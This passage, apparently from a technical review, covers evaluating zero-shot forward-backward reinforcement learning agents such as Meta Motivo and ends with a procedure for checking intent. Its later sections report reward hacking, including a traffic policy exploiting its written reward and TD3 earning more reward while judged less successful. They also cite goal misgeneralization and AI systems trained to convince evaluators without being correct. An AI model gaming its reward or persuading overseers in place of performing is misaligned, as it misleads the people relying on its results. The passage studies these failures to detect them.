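| Scene with several objects | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 5.7% | 7.2% |
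| Average | 40.8% | 37.5% |

With state inputs, the agent succeeded in 60% of maze trials but only 16% of trials with objects. It could often move one cube but almost never two. For someone who wants a robot arm to do several things in a row, the last rows are a better guide than the 40.8%.

Switching to images lowered the average by only 3 points, but the agent did much better in the two ordinary mazes and failed almost completely with exploratory data. Bagatella and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. Their forward-backward agent's success rate with exploratory data fell from 51.6% to 1.8%, while its average over all nine groups barely changed.

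The two studies disagree more about other methods. HILP averaged 38.0% in Bagatella and colleagues' experiments and 31.1% in Tu and colleagues', both with least squares. Even where the averages are close, individual scores can differ a lot. The forward-backward agent reached 36.8% in the large maze in one study and 52.4% in the other. If an evaluator takes the zero-shot score from one paper and the reference score from another, the gap between them may mostly reflect differences in tuning.

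### Comparison with a goal-conditioned agent

Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a reference agent themselves. They chose HILP because it can produce both a zero-shot agent and a goal-conditioned one. The goal-conditioned agent trained for a million steps on reaching goals. At test time it received the goal directly, while the zero-shot agent had to infer its task vector from reward labels. The goal-conditioned agent's score comes from the final checkpoints of three training runs, with 50 attempts at each task.

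The goal-conditioned agent succeeded in 37.7% of trials on average. The zero-shot agent succeeded in 31.1% with least squares (a normalized score of 82%) and 39.1% with BLS (104%). In this comparison, the shortfall came entirely from how the program computed z. This matters because changing the inference method takes seconds, while retraining takes hours.

Scoring 104% of the reference does not show that zero-shot agents match agents trained on the task. The reference agent failed in 62% of trials, so the zero-shot agent failed in most trials too. The reference agent also had to learn to reach every goal in the environment, and an agent trained for one goal would probably do better. Tu and colleagues tested only one goal-conditioned method, which they chose to match the zero-shot agent's features. Comparing against the strongest available method for each task would be a stricter test.

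The zero-shot agent with BLS did particularly well in several mazes, while the goal-conditioned agent was better on the two-cube and scene tasks. With only three training runs, the difference of 1.4 points between their averages is too small to rank them.

A goal-conditioned agent is a sensible reference only when the task is to reach a goal. Touati and colleagues trained one on the RND data and adapted it to ordinary rewards by averaging its goal vectors, weighted by reward. It reached 84% of offline TD3's performance in the maze and 62% on the quadruped, but only 17% on the walker and 2% on the cheetah, so beating it at running would prove little.

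### What an average hides

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five tasks has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds on four and always fails on the fifth, but they are very different to use. The first agent can fail on any task, though if its attempts are independent, a second try raises its chance of success to 96%. Retrying doesn't help the second agent on the fifth task, but a user who knows to avoid that task can rely on the agent completely for the other four.

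Forward-backward agents can fail in the second way. In Tu and colleagues' point-mass tests, the agent scored 823, 828 and 827 when the goal was in three of the corners, but 131 when it was in the bottom right. The average, 652, isn't close to any of these scores. Yang and colleagues' agent, trained on comparisons, failed at the same corner, which few recorded trajectories reach.

Some ways of averaging make such failures harder to see. For BREEZE, Zheng and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the results so that a single lucky run doesn't dominate. But if four of five runs score 700 and one scores 0, the ordinary mean is 560 and the interquartile mean is still 700. Someone who can do only one training run needs to know that a run can fail, so an evaluation should also report the worst run and the score on each task.

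### Separating the causes of the shortfall

A zero-shot agent can fall short because of its data, the dimension of its representation, its training or its task inference. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before changing anything.

Di Ventura and colleagues separate two of these causes mathematically. For a forward-backward agent, their bound on the lost value has the form

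$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q_r^{*}(s,a)-Q_r^{\text{agent}}(s,a)\right|\;\le\;C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$$

Here ε_rank is the error that remains in even the best F and B with d dimensions, and ε_fit measures how far the learned F and B are from the best ones. The constants depend on the reward and the discount factor. (They call the first term "inference error", but it comes from having too few dimensions and not from computing z badly.)

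They calculated both terms exactly in a gridworld with four rooms and 104 states. As the dimension d grew, the first error shrank and the second grew. Adding dimensions may therefore reduce one source of the shortfall while increasing the other, and someone who looks only at the final score won't notice.

Nobody can calculate these terms for a robot, but comparing four agents on the same task gives a rough substitute. The scores below continue the invented example, and each is an agent's return under the true reward.

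| Agent | Score | Loss from the previous row | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained online on the true reward | 900 | | |
| Trained offline on the true reward | 700 | 200 | Data |
| Trained offline on the projected reward | 650 | 50 | Dimension or task inference |
| Zero-shot | 560 | 90 | Training |

Touati and colleagues trained the first, second and fourth of these agents. The third shows how well an agent can still do the task when the learned features replace the reward. The split is approximate because offline learning adds its own errors, which count towards the data in the second row. In this example, a larger d could recover at most 50 points, so collecting better data should come first.

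More targeted experiments change one factor, such as the dataset, and hold the others fixed. Touati and colleagues' forward-backward maze agent scored 710 with RND data, 410 with APS data and 326 with Proto data. The amount of data matters too. When Zheng and colleagues cut the RND datasets to 100,000 transitions, the standard walker's score fell from 661 to 264 and the quadruped's from 671 to 176. With Proto data, the same cut lowered the walker's score less, from 650 to 415.

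The effect of the dimension d is harder to isolate. Training the same method with several values of d can give misleading results, as it did for HILP with task vectors inferred by least squares. Repeating the test with a second inference method would help show whether the features are the cause of the shortfall.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of training by keeping the data and tasks fixed and changing only how the networks learn. In experiments by Bagatella and colleagues, a forward-backward walker scored 811 when it received the body's state and 324 when it received images, while TD-JEPA scored 739 from the same images. The images therefore contained nearly everything the walker needed, but the standard forward-backward method failed to learn it. The gain that Zheng and colleagues report for one-step FB also comes from training.

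Task inference is the easiest cause of the shortfall to test because the networks stay frozen. Tu and colleagues tested Meta Motivo's base models on 50 target poses, using two ways to compute z. The humanoid reached 14% of the poses when they rewarded closeness to the pose and computed z by least squares, and 50% when they computed z by applying B to the target pose. An evaluator who tried only the first method would have badly underestimated what the policies could do.

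Combining these tests can narrow down the cause of a failure, such as the forward-backward agent's 1.9% success rate with two cubes. BLS raises that only to 3.1%, so a poor task vector is probably not the main problem. On the same data, HILP with BLS succeeds in 25.6% of trials, so the recordings contain usable behavior. The problem is therefore probably in the forward-backward features and policies, and a builder could reasonably try a different training method before recording more data.

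Such a diagnosis isn't possible for the puzzle. No zero-shot method in either study solved it in more than 19% of trials, whether from states or from images. If a directly trained agent solved it from the same recordings, that would show the recordings are sufficient. If strong directly trained agents also failed, the builder would have good reason to suspect the recordings first.

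## Checking whether the agent pursues what was meant

A normalized score measures how well an agent does on the reward as written. If that reward is wrong, the agent can match the reference score and still do something the user never wanted. Detecting this requires comparing the agent's behavior with what the user intended.

### Three gaps between intention and behavior

Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote a deliberately vague reward for Meta Motivo that shows how a reward can fail to specify the intended behavior. They wanted the humanoid to run, but the reward was simply 1 whenever its squared horizontal speed exceeded 2.

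The specification gap is the difference between what the person wants and the reward they write. Here any speed above about 1.4 meters per second earns the full reward, so a brisk walk can be enough. The formula also leaves out direction and posture.

The projection gap is the difference between the written reward and the projected reward. If the features in B can't represent the threshold sharply, the projected reward may rise gradually with speed, or be high for something that usually accompanies speed in the data. This gap comes from encoding tasks as vectors of d numbers, so a conventional agent, which trains on the reward as written, doesn't have it.

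The execution gap lies between the projected reward and the behavior. The humanoid may stumble, or move more slowly than the projected reward favors.

In the worst case, the gaps add up. Let u be a reward that expresses the intention exactly, r the written reward and r_B the projected one. Let δ be how much more projected reward the best policy would earn than the agent does. Replacing u with r_B changes the value of any policy by at most the largest difference between them, divided by 1−γ. Making this replacement for both the ideal policy and the agent's policy gives

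$$\text{loss under } u\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\max_s|u(s)-r(s)|+\max_s|r(s)-r_B(s)|\right)+\delta$$

The gaps can also offset each other. If the written reward has a loophole, an agent that optimizes it poorly may never find the loophole.

Because the objective is set after training, a user who notices a gap between the specified reward and what they meant can correct it without retraining the agent. But some intentions, such as covering a room evenly, can't be written as an additive reward, as *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* points out.

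The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect proxy, and goal misgeneralization, where the agent draws the wrong lesson from its training. Its example of misgeneralization is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. With a forward-backward agent whose state includes the coin, a user could look for this error before running the policy by checking whether the projected reward is higher for reaching the moved coin than for reaching the old location. If it is higher and the agent still goes to the old location, the fault is in execution.

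### What people saw when they watched Meta Motivo

Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 on 45 rewards and 50 target poses. For each task, the researchers trained three TD3 agents and used the best one. The raters didn't know which agent was which. They saw a written description of the task or a picture of the pose, and judged whether each agent had succeeded and which moved more naturally.

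The table also includes a separate test on the nine rewards that combine walking with an arm position. Each cell gives TD3's result first and Meta Motivo's second. The measured score is the average return for rewards and the success rate for poses.

| Tasks | Measured score | Judged successful | Judged more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards | 250 / 152 | 49.8% / 63.2% | 4% / 83% |
| 9 combined rewards | 181 / 133 | 26% / 58% | 0.4% / 98% |
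| 50 poses | 98% / 48% | 87.2% / 54.0% | 6% / 69% |

TD3 earned about 65% more reward across the 45 reward functions, but raters judged it successful less often. On average, these reward functions were therefore misspecified in the sense of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

The 13-point difference in judged success is less certain than it may seem with 50 raters, because they all watched the same videos and the result depends on 45 pairs of behaviors. Tirinzoni and colleagues reasonably describe the success rates as similar. The difference on the combined rewards is larger but comes from only nine tasks.

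The raters' standard was also looser than the reward formulas. A "high" hand meant one above the head in the description but above 1.8 meters in the reward, so a rater could accept a hand at 1.75 meters that received no reward. Natural movement may also have made some attempts look more successful, although raters sometimes called Meta Motivo human-like on tasks they thought it had failed.

For poses, the picture specified nearly everything that mattered, and the raters largely agreed with the measured scores. TD3 succeeded much more often than Meta Motivo. (One passage in the paper's appendix states the opposite, but the chart and measured scores both show TD3 ahead.) Meta Motivo's advantage in judged success therefore appeared only where the objective was open to interpretation.

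The study doesn't measure how much it helps to correct a reward quickly, because nobody rewrote a reward after seeing the result. The tests used the base model, which optimizes rewards less well than the large one. A stronger optimizer might find more loopholes, so the results may not apply to the large model.

### When human motion fills in what the reward omits

Given the reward for running, Meta Motivo ran forward, although running in any direction would have earned the reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the running clips go forward. In another test, one reward required the humanoid to stand with its right ankle above 0.5 meters, and another required it to stand with the ankle above 1.2 meters. The higher pose would satisfy both rewards, but the agent raised its foot only moderately for the lower threshold. TD3 produced completely unnatural behavior on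 such vague rewards.

These examples support the idea that human motion data supply what the reward omits, but they don't isolate the cause. Meta Motivo and TD3 differ in their whole training method as well as in their use of motion clips. Training TD3 on each reward with a discriminator that favors the same clips would be a cleaner test.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to stay close to familiar behavior. In its traffic example, a policy that exploits the written reward makes cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Its theorem compares a new policy with a base policy, such as ordinary driving. Let c be the correlation between the written and true rewards over the situations that the base policy visits. Let g_written and g_true be the new policy's average gains per step, measured in standard deviations of each reward. Then

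$$g_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{c}\left(g_{\text{written}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. The proof splits the written reward into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated remainder. A policy can exploit the remainder only by visiting different situations, and χ² limits how much it can gain that way.

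For example, suppose c is 0.8 and the written reward improves by 2 standard deviations. With χ² = 5, the true reward must improve by at least 0.82. With χ² = 16, the bound falls to −0.5, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as this outcome, where the new policy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

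The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about Meta Motivo, which penalizes a different measure of distance from its clips, and only weakly. But it suggests that motion data should help when the written reward roughly tracks the intention among ordinary movements and the desired behavior is fairly ordinary. An unusual request, like an exploit, requires a large departure from ordinary movement, so penalizing that departure discourages both.

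Meta Motivo's scores fit this pattern. It earned 82% to 88% of TD3's return for walking backward, and 75% to 86% for walking forward or sideways with its body low. For walking backward with its body low, it earned only 23%. The instruction was clear, and TD3's return of 280 out of 300 shows that the body was capable of the movement, but people rarely move this way.

ASE, the earlier method that also learns from motion clips, shows more directly how movements learned from the clips can override the specified task. When the task was to walk with both hands at medium height, it walked naturally but held its hands too high. Its return was 34% of TD3's, compared with 78% for Meta Motivo.

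A low score on an unusual task can have causes other than the motion data. Part of the shortfall on crawling and arm positions came from the projection gap, since the BLS method of Tu and colleagues reduced the shortfall by changing only the task vector.

### RoboSteer

RoboSteer, a benchmark released in October 2026, tests whether humanoid models both produce plausible movement and follow added instructions. *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* introduces the benchmark and reports results for nine models. Level 1 gives a model a condition, such as a description or part of a motion. Level 2 adds a constraint, such as moving faster or keeping the arms still. Level 3 combines text, speech, video and images in one sequence.

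The generation score measures how closely the motion matches a reference and its input. RoboSteer multiplies this score by how closely the model followed the instructions at each level. The table shows six models with text input and three with the other inputs they accept.

| Model | Input | Generation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Text | 114.1 | 68.4 | 16.1 | 42.1 |
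| LoM | Text | 104.6 | 66.3 | 16.8 | 39.3 |
| MotionCraft | Text | 114.9 | 64.0 | 22.7 | 40.7 |
| TextOp | Text | 82.7 | 43.5 | 20.4 | 31.1 |
| UniAct | Text | 102.4 | 58.0 | 12.8 | 37.1 |
| UH-1 | Text | 96.6 | 49.0 | 18.5 | 38.2 |
| Video2Robot | Video | 119.3 | 92.0 | 23.7 | 35.0 |
| LDA | Music | 94.0 | 94.0 | – | – |
| BFM-Zero | Joint rotations | 95.4 | 95.4 | – | – |

Only BFM-Zero uses forward-backward training. It has the highest Level 1 score in the table, but that score doesn't measure steering, because BFM-Zero was tested only on reproducing a fully specified motion. For that task, RoboSteer sets the instruction-following factor to 1 by definition. BFM-Zero has no score for constraints or combined instructions, so the benchmark doesn't show how well forward-backward agents follow either.

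The levels apparently use separate tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. If each level multiplied the previous level's score by another factor of at most 1, scores could not rise, yet they are higher at Level 3. This increase doesn't mean that combined instructions are easier than single constraints.

The pass rates for individual constraints are more informative. Dividing each model's score after the constraint by its score before gives these ranges for the six text models.

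| Constraint | What counts as a pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Move faster or slower | The motion is shorter or longer than the reference | 50–56% |
| Go left or right | The robot ends at least 10 cm away, within 60 degrees of that direction | 0–25% |
| Follow a path | The path has the requested shape, such as a circle | 0–37% |
| Do two actions in order | A video model recognizes both in the right order | 12–26% |
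| Repeat an action | A video model counts the requested number | 4–16% |
| Keep the arms or legs still | Those limbs average at most 0.10 m/s while the rest of the body moves | 0.3–11% |

A model that ignored the speed instruction would pass about half the time if requests for faster and slower motion were equally common, so pass rates of 50–56% indicate almost no control over speed. All six models did worse on the left-or-right test than a robot walking in a random direction, which would pass a third of the time. Some failures may come from the input, because a small language model first merged each action and constraint into one instruction.

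### A procedure for checking intent

Before running the agent, the user should write one sentence describing the intended behavior and a short list of things the agent must not do. Someone who hasn't seen the reward formula can then judge the result, as the raters did for Meta Motivo. The thresholds below are rules of thumb, and a robot working near people needs stricter ones.

1. **Inspect the projected reward.** The user runs the earlier pair test on fresh states and displays the 20 states with the highest projected reward. To pass, at least 95% of the pairs must have the right order, and all 20 states must fit the sentence. If a state earns the written reward but doesn't fit the sentence, the written reward needs changing. If it fits neither, the task vector is suspect.

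2. **Watch rollouts.** The agent runs from 20 different starting states in simulation. To pass, it must succeed every time and do nothing on the forbidden list. Even 20 successes only show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 86%. Showing that it is above 95% takes 59 successes in a row.

3. **Vary the wording or labels.** The user computes the task vector from five fresh samples of labels, or from five paraphrases if the input is language. All five policies must pass the rollout check. The user then changes the meaning slightly, for example from a hand at medium height to a high one. Someone watching 20 unlabeled videos, ten for each version, should match at least 18 to the right instruction. An agent with ASE's habit of raising its hands too high could give consistent results for every paraphrase and still fail this test.

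4. **Test a constraint that the reward doesn't mention.** For the running reward, this could be running forward. The user measures the direction with a fixed rule like RoboSteer's, then adds a term that asks for the opposite direction. To pass, the agent must run forward in all 20 rollouts without the term and backward in all 20 with it. If it doesn't run forward by default, the reward needs to specify the direction. If it can't run backward on request, either the motion data are overriding the instruction or the agent never learned the skill.

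When a rollout goes wrong, comparing the written reward with the observer's judgment helps to locate the gap.

| Written reward earned | Observer's judgment | Likely cause and next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | Failure | Specification gap: rewrite the reward |
| Low | Success | The reward is stricter than the intention: loosen it, or keep it if the precision matters |
| Low | Failure, with high projected reward | Projection gap: try another inference method |
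| Low | Failure, with low projected reward | Execution gap: search over z, or improve the data or training |

To judge whether the selected policy earns a low projected reward, the user can score policies for other task vectors on the same reward. If one of them earns clearly more, the agent could do better on its own objective.

The user should set aside some starting states for a final check, because a reward edited until the videos look right may produce behavior that looks right only from the starting states in those videos. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. A forward-backward agent doesn't train on the observer's judgments, so the pressure toward behavior that only looks right comes from the user's edits alone and is much weaker, but a final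 check from unseen starting states takes little effort.
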